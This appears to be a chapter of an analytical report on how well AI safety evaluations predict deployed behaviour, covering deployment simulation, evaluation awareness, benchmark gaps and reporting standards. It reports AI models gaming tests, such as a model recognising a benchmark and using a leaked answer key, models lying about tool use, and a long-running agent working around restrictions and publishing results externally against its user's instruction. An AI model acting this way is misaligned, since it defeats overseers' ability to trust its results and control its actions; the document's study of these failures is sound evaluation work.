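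A success on a capability test is usually good evidence even if the AI model recognises the test, unless recognising it helps the model to cheat. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had guessed that it was being tested on BrowseComp, a benchmark of research skills, and had then found the answer key online and used it.

The sceptical view is most convincing when an AI model that can recognise tests passes one for deliberate misbehaviour, such as deception or sabotage. Unsafe models might well pass such a test as often as safe ones, and nobody has measured how often they do. A developer could make a pass more informative by suppressing the model's awareness that it is being tested, as Apollo Research and OpenAI did, or by making the test harder to distinguish from real use. Both methods leave some doubt about whether the model still recognised the test. The most direct way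 to reduce that doubt is to compare test results with the system's behaviour after release.

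## Evaluations checked against real use

The most direct way to test how well an evaluation predicts deployed behaviour is to forecast how often a behaviour will occur, release the system and count the occurrences. OpenAI did this with Deployment Simulation, which partly avoids the extrapolator's circle by using real conversations as test prompts. Most narrower checks by other researchers found larger gaps between evaluation results and deployed behaviour.

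### How Deployment Simulation works

Suppose GPT-5.2 is in use and OpenAI wants to know how GPT-5.4 will behave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* sets out five steps:

1. Take a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with GPT-5.2. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and delete everything after it.
2. Have GPT-5.4 write the next reply.
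3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix the grading instructions for each kind of misbehaviour, and have another AI model count the replies that contain it. The share of replies is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same instructions to GPT-5.4's real conversations and compare the two rates.

The simulation covers only one reply, so it misses what follows, such as a real user who might respond to a bad answer by asking for more of the same. OpenAI's researchers tried simulating several turns in early experiments and found no meaningful improvement.

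The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 Thinking, and about 200,000 each were with the Thinking versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers excluded corporate accounts, conversations with attached files, and anything sent through the API, the programming interface that other companies use to build products. A pharmacy chain's helpline would normally use the API, so the study provides little direct evidence about it.

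The researchers tracked 20 categories. Eleven covered disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as the AI model claiming to have finished a task it hadn't done.

### The forecasts for GPT-5.4

OpenAI registered its forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. After the release, the researchers made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They therefore made the forecasts they analysed without knowledge of the outcomes, but not entirely before release. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

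The simulation was compared with two other ways of forecasting the rates. One assumed that every rate would stay the same as it had been for GPT-5.2. The other used Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had made earlier AI models misbehave. OpenAI uses this set in its release decisions. This second method used a formula fitted to earlier AI models to convert results on those prompts into forecast rates, and it covered only nine categories, all of them disallowed content.

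To score a forecast rate $q$, the researchers used the number of replies sampled after release, $N$, and the number that contained the misbehaviour, $K$:

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\Big[K \ln q + (N-K)\ln(1-q)\Big]$$

A forecast has a higher loss when it assigned a lower probability to the observed count. For each rival, the table shows the number of categories in which the simulation had the lower loss. The p-value is the probability of an average advantage at least as large as the one observed if the simulation were no better than the rival.

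| Stage | Against GPT-5.2's rates | Against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March forecasts | 11 of 20 (p = 0.64) | 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) |
| 20 April forecasts | 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
| After corrections | 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

The corrections fixed errors that had made both rival methods look worse than they were. One data-entry error, for instance, put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7. Because the researchers found an error in the Challenging Prompts estimates only after seeing the outcomes, they don't treat the final p-value of 0.047 as confirmation. They also accept that the study doesn't support the claim that the simulation beats assuming no change.

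### How large the errors were

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) mostly measures error as a factor, the larger of $q/r$ and $r/q$, where $q$ is the forecast and $r$ is the real rate. A forecast of 10 and a real rate of 20 give an error of 2, as do a forecast of 20 and a real rate of 10. It reports a median error of 1.5.

The simulation's forecasts for GPT-5.4 varied widely in accuracy. The best was for lying about tools, which GPT-5.2 had done in 65 of every 100,000 replies. The simulation forecast a rise to 198 for GPT-5.4, and the real figure was 207. The worst was for "calculator hacking", in which an AI model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but there were 35.2, about 21 times as many.

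Across 60 forecasts (20 categories for each of three releases), the logarithms of the forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91. Much of this correlation arises because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. In the published figures for GPT-5.4, the real rates have a correlation of about 0.88 with the simulation's forecasts and about 0.87 with GPT-5.2's old rates. The median error is about 1.5 for both.

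The simulation's main advantage is supposed to be predicting changes. Among disallowed-content categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for Challenging Prompts. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* attributes the 54% to "standard tests" in general, but the figure applies only to Challenging Prompts and these nine categories.

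Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were on extremism. No AI model failed any of the extremism prompts, so the test could only predict no change. Without extremism, the scores are 9 of 10 for the simulation and 7 of 10 for Challenging Prompts. Across small and large changes, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16. For GPT-5.4, the only release with blind forecasts, each method was right in 7 of 9 cases.

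The simulation was also more accurate than GPT-5.2's old rates in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, and in 3 of the 9 that didn't. OpenAI reasonably argues that large changes matter most to a release decision. But selecting the categories that changed favours the simulation, because the old rates forecast those categories badly, and nobody knows before release which ones they will be.

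A developer also has to decide whether to believe a forecast of a large change. The forecast for GPT-5.4 differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by a factor of at least 1.5 in eight categories, and the real rate moved in the forecast direction in five of them. The developer might do better to compare two simulated rates, as OpenAI's researchers did for their direction figures, because any constant bias in the simulation would then cancel out.

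### Why some forecasts missed

A forecast can go wrong because users start asking different things or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the product. To separate these two causes, the researchers also ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release. These conversations had the right mix of requests, so any remaining difference from GPT-5.4's real replies had to come from the simulation.

The largest errors came mostly from differences between the simulation and the product. If the simulation had reproduced the product perfectly, the worst error would have been about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was their software for generating replies, which differed from the software behind ChatGPT. They say they have since fixed this.

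Rates also varied while a single AI model was in use. In the median category, they varied more within a release than between consecutive releases, although OpenAI was changing its system prompts at the same time. The researchers conclude that they should probably have sampled only the most recent conversations.

Tool use is harder to test because a coding agent may make hundreds of requests to outside systems, and letting an unreleased AI model act on the real ones could cause the harm that the test is supposed to predict. OpenAI had another AI model generate the systems' responses, using the original conversation, a copy of the code and a database of past responses. It then used a third model to distinguish real sessions from simulated ones. This model mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time at first and 49.5% of the time with all the aids, which is about the rate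 expected from guessing. The paper gives forecasts for GPT-5.5 in this setting but no later rates to compare them with, so it shows that the simulation looks realistic but not whether its forecasts are accurate.

### How often the conversations looked like a test

The researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations came from real use or an evaluation. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations as evaluations, 5.1% of simulated ones, and between 98.9% and 100% of those from each group of conventional tests. It seemed to rely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called `solution.py`. Many of the real conversations it mislabelled involved homework or users trying out what ChatGPT could do.

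GPT-5.2's reasoning while it wrote its replies followed a similar pattern. References to how the model was being overseen appeared in the reasoning for 0.12% of real replies and 0.08% of simulated ones. In conventional tests, the rate ranged from 0.8% to 76%.

All of this work used GPT-5.2 on conversations it had originally taken part in. But a new model has to continue conversations in which an older model wrote the earlier replies, and it might detect that those replies don't sound like its own.

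### What the comparison leaves out

Conventional tests did badly in this study partly because they weren't designed to do what it measured. Testers often choose extreme prompts to find severe failures, however rare.

Deployment Simulation is weak at measuring rare failures. OpenAI says it can't be expected to measure misbehaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure happens once in ten million replies, a simulation of a million replies has only about a 10% chance of containing one.

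New kinds of misbehaviour are also difficult to find in advance. The simulation would have revealed calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but the researchers established this only afterwards, and the behaviour was fairly common. They found no other new kind in these releases, so they could test the search on only one case.

OpenAI also designed the method, ran it, graded it and reported the results, though it published several that were unfavourable to the method. Outsiders can't repeat the work without the private conversations. The same AI grader labelled both the simulated and the real replies, which could hide its errors. If it missed half of all deceptive replies in both sets, the forecast would look accurate even though the predicted and measured rates were both half the true figure. The researchers had validated their graders, but they acknowledge that spotting deception often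 depends on finding evidence of intent in an AI model's written reasoning.

A forecast may cover only part of a product. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, released with the model, now includes estimates of how often the model will produce disallowed content. These estimates exclude the product's other safeguards, so OpenAI expects the real rates to be lower.

### Trying it with public conversations

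Outsiders could use the method if public conversations were similar enough to private ones. WildChat is a collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. The participants got free access to ChatGPT and agreed to the release of their anonymised chats. OpenAI's researchers had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 rewrite the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations. The average error was 2.44 with WildChat, compared with 1.75 with recent private conversations. Predictions based on WildChat about which of two AI models would behave better were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

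Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, report a companion analysis with two more AI models. Individual forecasts could be far off, with the range containing 95% of them extending to an error of about 11. The forecasts were worst for six kinds of misbehaviour involving tools and long tasks, where the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. Chats in 2023 were mostly short, and about two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages.

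Sheahan and Carroll also ran 15 AI models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. They could compare the ranking of 11 of these models with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that creates artificial conversations meant to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of models. Sheahan and Carroll don't know whether this is because ordinary chats reveal something about high-stakes behaviour or because Petri's average score mostly reflects ordinary faults, such as giving in too easily. Neither ranking was checked against how the other companies' AI models behave in real use.

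### A long-running agent

All of these forecasts concern single replies. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an AI model that could work on a problem for hours or days. The company let a limited number of employees use it under monitoring, and the model behaved in ways the existing evaluations hadn't revealed. Earlier models had stopped at a restriction and gone back to the user, but this one often kept looking for a way round it. In one case it published results outside the company after its user had told it to post them only internally.

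OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from these incidents, trained the AI model to retain instructions for longer, and added a monitor that examines whole sequences of actions. It then restored limited access. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and it judged the missed cases to be minor. The replay is only a rough check because the model may not have attempted the same things the second time.

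Replaying old conversations one reply at a time would probably not have predicted the new AI model's misbehaviour, because each action could look acceptable on its own and the older models had given up before reaching the situations in which the new one misbehaved. The account is a single case from the company concerned and gives no rates, but it is enough to show that a set of evaluations can miss something important.

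### The tested system and the product

Evaluators usually test an AI model through the API, but most people use a finished product. For *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) put the same 401 questions to GPT-5.3 Instant through the API and through the ChatGPT website, with and without web search. They asked each question three times in each of the four set-ups and collected 4,812 responses. The questions came from BBQ, a test of social bias, and SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge.

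| Benchmark | Web search | API accuracy | Website accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | Off | 81.9% | 79.1% |
| BBQ | On | 77.8% | 75.9% |
| SafetyBench | Off | 88.5% | 85.9% |
| SafetyBench | On | 80.6% | 84.4% |

Without search, the website was slightly less accurate on both benchmarks, though the difference was statistically significant only on SafetyBench. Turning search on made a bigger difference than switching from one to the other, and it reversed their order on SafetyBench. The two also relied on different evidence, since only 4% of the web pages they cited for a question appeared in both answers.

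Some of this is randomness, since an AI model can answer the same question differently twice. On SafetyBench without search, two API answers to the same question disagreed 4.3% of the time, and two website answers disagreed 8.2% of the time. An API answer and a website answer disagreed 10.3% of the time, so randomness doesn't explain all of it.

Encarnación and colleagues also argue that a safeguard is useless if a user can get past it by asking again. Their evidence is thin, because they saw only six refusals, all to questions about social bias. The audit covers one AI model and logged-out users, and it keeps the questions fixed, so it tests only whether the evaluated system is the same as the product. The two were nearly the same in accuracy but differed in sources.

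### Biology benchmarks and laboratory work

A benchmark can also be a poor guide because it leaves out the person using the AI model. Leading AI models outperform experts on some tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, which has raised fears that they could help beginners do dangerous work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet only. Over eight weeks, the participants worked on their own on tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus.

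Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). The ratio of the rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, which is consistent with AI cutting the completion rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it. Even if AI had doubled the rate, a trial of this size would have had well under a 50% chance of producing a statistically significant result.

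The results for partial progress were slightly different, with more people in the AI group reaching 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. In an analysis planned after the results were in, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI models often gave wrong answers about which materials to order. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

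So despite their high benchmark scores, the AI models did not give beginners a large advantage in the laboratory. But the trial used models from mid-2025, so it can't rule out a larger effect with today's models. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends treating any single trial as evidence about one specific configuration of people, tasks and AI system. This trial also switched off some safeguards that the public products have.

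### Code that passes the tests

Software offers a more direct comparison, because project maintainers regularly decide whether to accept other people's code. METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 fixes written by five AI models and, as a baseline, 47 human fixes that the projects had previously accepted. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI model had written each fix. They approved only 68% of the human fixes.

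METR divided the maintainers' approval rates by that 68%, so an AI model with 34% of its fixes approved would get an adjusted score of 50%. These adjusted scores were on average 24 percentage points below the automatic test scores. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected fixes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke other parts of the software or didn't fix the bug.

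An earlier, smaller study, METR's *Research Update* (2025), found much the same on 18 real tasks. AI agents often wrote code that worked but needed further changes before anyone could use it.

METR doesn't conclude that AI models can't write acceptable code. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a fix after a review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later ones may do better. METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every fix that failed the automatic tests. It checked this assumption on only 27 problems, and OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark suggests that the tests reject good fixes more often than METR's check found. The true gap may therefore be somewhat smaller.

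### Which tests predicted which behaviour

Deployment Simulation predicted the rates of fairly common misbehaviour in ordinary chats, usually to within a factor of two or three. The previous version's rates predicted them about as well on average, so the simulation is most useful as a warning of change. Its errors are large enough that a developer should investigate a warning before acting on it. Public conversations gave rougher estimates of the same rates, and poor estimates for work with tools.

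Tests made of difficult prompts were better at comparing AI models than at predicting how often a behaviour would occur. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* gives another example, from a study of whether AI models respect warnings. Models that often reasoned about being overseen respected warnings more often in real use than in similar tests, the opposite of what one would expect if they were on their best behaviour in tests. The test scores did not accurately predict how often models would comply in real use. But models that did better in the test still tended to do better in use, so the test could have helped a developer choose between two of them.

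The biology and coding benchmarks each tested only part of a job, and made the AI models look more useful than they were in practice. The biology benchmarks tested whether a model could answer laboratory questions, but getting a beginner through an experiment takes more than that. The coding benchmarks tested whether a model's code passed a project's tests, but code can pass those tests and still be rejected by the project's maintainers.

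None of these studies found a test that had successfully forecast rare catastrophes or misbehaviour over long tasks. OpenAI learned how its long-running agent behaved by letting a few people use it, with monitoring and a way to stop it.

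## What should be reported with an evaluation result

In the example with the 20% prior, a pass reduced the chance that the system was unsafe to 7% if unsafe AI models couldn't recognise the test, and left it at 20% if they all could. The pharmacy chain needs to know which kind of test the developer ran before it can use either figure, and it can't tell from sales material that reports only a pass.

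### Averaging over an unknown condition

A reader who doesn't know some condition $c$ of a test has to allow for every value it might have had. The probability of a score $s$ under a hypothesis $H$ is then an average:

$$P(s \mid H) = \sum_c P(s \mid H, c)\,P(c \mid H)$$

Suppose the chain thinks it equally likely that the test was recognisable or not, whether the system is safe or unsafe. An unsafe system passes 30% of the time on a test it can't recognise and 95% of the time on one it can, so on average it passes 62.5% of the time. A safe system passes 95% of the time either way. After a bare pass, meaning one reported without its conditions, the chance that the system is unsafe is

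$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.625}{0.2 \times 0.625 + 0.8 \times 0.95} = \frac{0.125}{0.885} \approx 14\%$$

If the chain only buys systems with less than a 10% chance of being unsafe, it will turn this one down. If the developer had shown that the test was hard for the system to recognise, the estimated chance would have been 7% and the chain would have bought it. Leaving out the test conditions can therefore hurt a developer that ran a good test.

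A pass reported without the record behind it is still some evidence of safety, because a safe system is about 1.5 times as likely as an unsafe one to produce it. It is weaker evidence than a pass on a test known to be unrecognisable as a test, for which the ratio is 3.2. Boyd's claim that a result can't test a theory without that record therefore looks too strong here.

The chain gets even that much only because it has some idea how often systems pass each kind of test and how common each kind is, so it can fill in the terms of the sum. Someone who found "97.3" on a scrap of paper could fill in none of them, and Boyd would be right about that person. Most readers of AI evaluations are somewhere in between, since they recognise the benchmark's name and know roughly how developers tend to run it.

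### When developers choose what to leave out

The 14% figure assumes that a developer's silence about how recognisable the test was is uninformative. But developers whose tests were hard to recognise have a good reason to say so. If half of them do, and developers with recognisable tests never mention it, silence makes it more likely that the test was recognisable. The chance that the system is unsafe after a pass reported without this information then rises to about 16%. If every developer with a hard-to-recognise test said so, silence would mean that the test was recognisable, and the chance would be 20%.

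Averaging also requires that safe and unsafe systems face the same mix of tests. For example, 99% of safe systems and 90% of unsafe ones might pass an easy test, while 60% of safe systems and 20% of unsafe ones pass a hard test. A pass on either test is evidence of safety. But if developers of unsafe systems suspect a problem and choose the easy test 80% of the time, while developers of safe systems choose the hard one 80% of the time, unsafe systems pass 76% of the time and safe ones about 68%. A pass reported without naming the test is then slight evidence that the system is *unsafe*.

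These figures are invented, but developers do have such choices. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) cites research finding that companies had tested several variants of a model to do well on particular benchmarks, or compared their models with rivals' outdated scores. It also mentions developers who publish results only for models with safeguards applied. Those results may understate how dangerous a model would be if someone bypassed its safeguards.

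Readers need to know what else the developer ran, because even a perfect description of the published test doesn't solve this problem. An unsafe system has an 83% chance ($1 - 0.7^5$) of passing at least one of five independent tests of the unrecognisable kind. If the developer runs all five and publishes one pass, the chance that the system is unsafe is about 17% instead of 7%. One remedy is preregistration, in which evaluators record their plans before collecting data so that others can check whether the published result is the one they planned.

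### A rule for what to report

Nobody can list every condition of a test. A workable rule is that evaluators must report a condition if changing it could change the conclusion. Suppose a reader will accept a system when the chance that it is unsafe, $P(U)$, is below some threshold $t$. A condition matters to that reader if it has two plausible values, $c_1$ and $c_2$, such that

$$P(U \mid s, c_1) < t < P(U \mid s, c_2)$$

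With a threshold of 10%, the chain needs to know whether the test was recognisable, because 7% and 20% fall on either side of that threshold. A more cautious buyer with a threshold of 5% would reject the system in both cases, so it doesn't need this information.

The difficulty Wallis raised about data models applies here too, since the people who produce a result may not know what others will use it for. A developer can only cover the readers it expects, so it should name the uses it had in mind. Evaluators also can't know to report a condition that nobody suspects, such as the time zone of Weber's recordings, so they should keep far more than they publish. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends keeping complete logs of what the AI model and any AI grader did, along with the settings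 and the exact version of the test code.

A single test condition, such as the answer format, can change the conclusion drawn from an evaluation. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test measures how well AI models find problems in laboratory procedures. In its report on o3, OpenAI gave both o3 and the older o1 a score of 59%, which suggests that o3 was no better at this task. OpenAI had used a format with one right answer to each question. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) point out in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that SecureBio later tested both models in a harder format, where they had to pick out every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%.

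The easier format may have been unable to separate the two AI models, although the questions also differed slightly. OpenAI said which format it used, but readers had no indication that the choice might matter. OpenAI could hardly have given the comparison, because SecureBio published its recommended method after OpenAI's report.

### Applying the rule

The rule picks out at least eight conditions for most evaluations:

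| Condition | What to state | How it could change the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The exact AI model, and which company's servers ran it | Some providers run the same AI model in a weakened form |
| Safeguards | Which filters and other protections were on | The product may have more or fewer |
| Harness | Prompts, tools and memory | It moved GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by 36 points |
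| Budget | Limits on tokens, time and money, and the reasoning effort | A low limit can make a dangerous agent look harmless |
| Attempts | How many per task, and whether one success is enough | An agent that succeeds 70% of the time can score 17% or 99.8% over five attempts |
| Grader | Who or what graded, and how often people disagreed | Faulty grading can hide failures or invent them |
| Exclusions | Tasks and attempts left out, and how cheating counted | METR's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol ran from 11 hours to over 270 |
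| Signs of awareness | How often the AI model mentioned a test, and any search for unspoken signs | Good behaviour may be limited to tests |

Evaluators should also say whether they adjusted their prompts on the same questions they used for the final score. If they did, some of the improvement will be luck, as it would be if they ran a test five times and published only the best result. The International Network calls adjusting prompts on the scored questions one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the questions for adjustments and keeping the other 20–30% for the final score.

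Readers also need a margin of error. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian government department ISED gives the example of an AI model that gets 83 of 100 questions right. The 95% confidence interval for that score runs from 74% to 89%, so another model that scores 87 may not be better.

A score can also mean little without something to compare it with. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's results on six chemistry and biology tests only with those of earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts and found that the model had beaten them on three of the tests and might have matched them on the others. However, the experts had taken a harder version of one of the six tests.

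The pharmacy chain's perfect score can serve as an example of what a fuller report would look like. The bare version is "Our AI model refused 100% of harmful requests." With invented details, an adequate version might read:

> In March the developer tested version 2.1 of its AI model on its own servers, with the output filter on and no tools. The test had 1,000 prompts in English, each a plain request for help with a crime. The model had one attempt at each prompt, with no further conversation. Another model graded the replies and passed them all. Two people reread 100 randomly chosen replies and found harmful help in 2. The developer left out 12 other prompts because the system returned no reply. Two earlier versions had failed some of the same prompts, and the developer trained the model further each time. In 40 cases the model's written reasoning mentioned that this might be a test, and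 nobody checked whether it had recognised the test in other cases without saying so. With the filter off, 31 replies failed. The test contained no questions about medicines.

A thousand clean trials had seemed to the chain to limit the failure rate to 0.3%. But two of the 100 reread replies were harmful, so the best estimate is 2%, and the rate could be as high as about 6%. Even if the readers had found no harmful replies, checking 100 could only have ruled out rates above about 3%. To support the 0.3% figure, people would have to read all 1,000 replies, or the developer would need separate evidence that its grader almost never misses a failure.

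The further training is another reason for doubt, because the model may have learned to handle these particular prompts. If the chain plans to connect without the filter, it should expect failures on at least 3% of such requests. The chain can also see from the final sentence that the test didn't cover the helpline's main risk.

### What existing standards ask for

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the federal measurement agency NIST, released a draft guideline for automated benchmarks in January 2026. The draft, NIST AI 800-2, includes a section on analysing and reporting results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described the guideline as voluntary and invited comments until 31 March. The International Network was still citing the draft in July. According to *Agents IA* (2026), a summary by the Swiss technology site DCOD, the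 draft recommends that evaluators document settings such as reasoning effort, and gives 500,000 weighted tokens as an example of a budget for an AI agent.

The International Network, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, based its guidance partly on this draft. The guidance covers most of the conditions in the table and is unusually clear about evaluation awareness. It recommends that evaluators report any remarks a model makes about being tested and discuss how these might affect the result.

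STREAM is a voluntary standard for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. McCaslin and colleagues developed it with 23 experts and provide a three-page template. The standard's 28 questions include the exact model version, the safeguards, the elicitation, the number of runs and the grader. Developers should also report what result would have disproved their conclusion, how long they had to interpret the results before release, and whether anyone disagreed. None of the questions covers signs of evaluation awareness. McCaslin and colleagues stress that STREAM assesses only the reporting, so a badly designed test can get full marks.

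*Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) collects results that others have published, combines them with information about the benchmark and the AI model, and flags what is missing. A card also shows exactly what a score refers to. For instance, "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" refers to the model's accuracy on the advanced questions in a 500-problem version of the benchmark. The cards are useful for finding gaps in reporting, but no field is compulsory, so nobody has to fill those gaps.

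The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to a legal requirement. Signing is voluntary, but developers who sign can use the code to show that they meet their duties under the EU AI Act. An appendix on safety and security requires their evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, as the International Network notes. For external validity, a developer has to show that results obtained under test conditions carry over to real conditions. This is more demanding than listing the test conditions, because a developer could fill in every row of the table and still have no evidence that its test resembles actual use.

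The Act also contains binding rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) describes provisions on testing, on what data are assumed to measure, and on the information that deployers receive. It proposes going further with a "Validity Case", in which an institution states the claim it relies on, gives the evidence, and accepts independent review. If the evidence falls short, the institution has to narrow the use, find more evidence or withdraw the claim. The pharmacy chain would have to defend the claim that its helpline is safe for people asking about medicines, and showing that the helpline refused 1,000 requests for help with crimes would do little to support that claim.

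Current guidance is most detailed for capability benchmarks. STREAM's first version covers only these, and the International Network's guidance explicitly excludes refusal tests, propensity evaluations and most questions about AI agents. The chain's perfect score comes from a refusal test, which neither document was written to cover, though most of the same conditions apply.

### What developers report

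Reed and colleagues compared three reports from spring 2025 against STREAM, choosing those on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro partly because they were among the most detailed available. Of the 23 criteria summarised across the reports, eight were fully met by at least one report and another eight were partly met by at least one. No report met the other seven, which included giving an example question, describing the elicitation in full, and saying what would have disproved the conclusion.

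The same company could report one test more fully than another. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for a test of laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long questions about biological risks. The best-reported test met 11 of 23 criteria in Anthropic's report and 5 of 19 in Google DeepMind's.

All three researchers had helped to write STREAM, and the scoring involved judgement. However, two of them usually scored each test separately, and the companies had a chance to object. The reports also came out before STREAM did, so the study can't show whether developers have followed it since.

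Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues audited far more results, about 102,000 for 5,816 AI models on 635 benchmarks, but in much less detail. For 96.5% of the combinations of AI model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result was missing. Where a developer and an outside party had both reported a score, the outside parties' records contained 16.6% of these settings and the developers' contained none. Some gaps may be due to whoever entered the results in the databases, so the audit is better evidence about what readers can easily find than about what developers have disclosed somewhere.

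The audit also found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. When several organisations reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold about half the time. Unless the settings are reported, a reader can't tell whether such a difference comes from the harness, the budget or a mistake.

### Cost and length

Filling in forms takes time, and Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues note that developers have rarely adopted documentation that duplicates their existing work. But evaluation software can automatically record most of the conditions in the table, including the version, the settings and the number of attempts. Producing new evidence takes more work, for instance having people check the grader or repeating a test without safeguards. Evaluators who lack the resources for this can still say in one sentence that they didn't do it,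 so that readers don't assume they did.

*When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026) accepts that public documents have to leave things out to be readable, but argues that readers should still be able to follow the main steps from the task to the result, and from the result to the judgement about risk. Its main example is the persuasion section of OpenAI's report on GPT-4o, which gave the model an overall rating of "Medium" risk. The model's speech had rated low, and its text had only "marginally" crossed into medium. People are likely to repeat the "Medium" label without that qualification.

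The reporting rule helps decide what to cut. The conditions that could reverse the conclusion belong next to the score, and the rest can go in an appendix or a database. The fuller report on the pharmacy chain's test is about 150 words, short enough to fit on a page of sales material.

### Secrets, dangerous details and leaked questions

Developers can reasonably treat a harness that took months to build as a trade secret, but they have much less reason to withhold the number of attempts or whether a filter was on. A developer that keeps its harness private can also publish a score from a standard one.

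Some details are dangerous to publish, such as questions about making weapons or a method for getting past safeguards. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave these out of the report, give them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that body. ISED similarly suggests different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for the developer that has to fix the problem. Evaluators can withhold a dangerous set of questions and instead publish an account of how they wrote and checked it, perhaps with some harmless made-up examples.

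Publishing questions also makes contamination more likely. Evaluators sometimes add a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that helps them detect contamination afterwards. Keeping questions private is safer. ISED thinks evaluators may have to withhold a large share, because developers can use published questions to generate similar ones for training. NIST has started a programme that tests AI models on data they can't have seen. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, the programme will begin with models that process both images and text.

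However, if the questions are private, readers have to rely on someone else to check that they are sound. OpenAI's engineers could find faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified because they could read them. Reed and colleagues argue that readers can learn a good deal about a test from even one published example question, and that publishing one keeps most of the benefit of privacy.

### Can auditors stand in for disclosure?

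Governments already see evaluation results that the public doesn't. A March presentation by NIST (2026) describes agreements that give CAISI privileged access to AI models before and after release and allow it to share results confidentially. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, and that developers often supplied models with their safeguards reduced or removed. Testing models this way helps find dangerous capabilities. But a buyer such as a pharmacy chain can't use the results unless somebody publishes them, and results from a model without safeguards don't describe the product it would buy.

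A public statement from an auditor could help buyers, but it is also a kind of test result, and its value depends on how the auditor works. In the earlier example, a bare pass left a 14% chance that the system was unsafe. If an auditor examines the private details and endorses 90% of unrecognisable tests but only 20% of recognisable ones, an endorsement lowers that chance to about 10%, more than halfway to the 7% that full disclosure would have given. If the auditor instead endorses 80% of recognisable tests, the chance stays at about 14%, and the endorsement gives buyers almost no new information.

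An auditor should publish what it was allowed to see, who paid for the work, and how often it has declined to endorse a test. None of this would reveal a developer's trade secrets or dangerous test questions.
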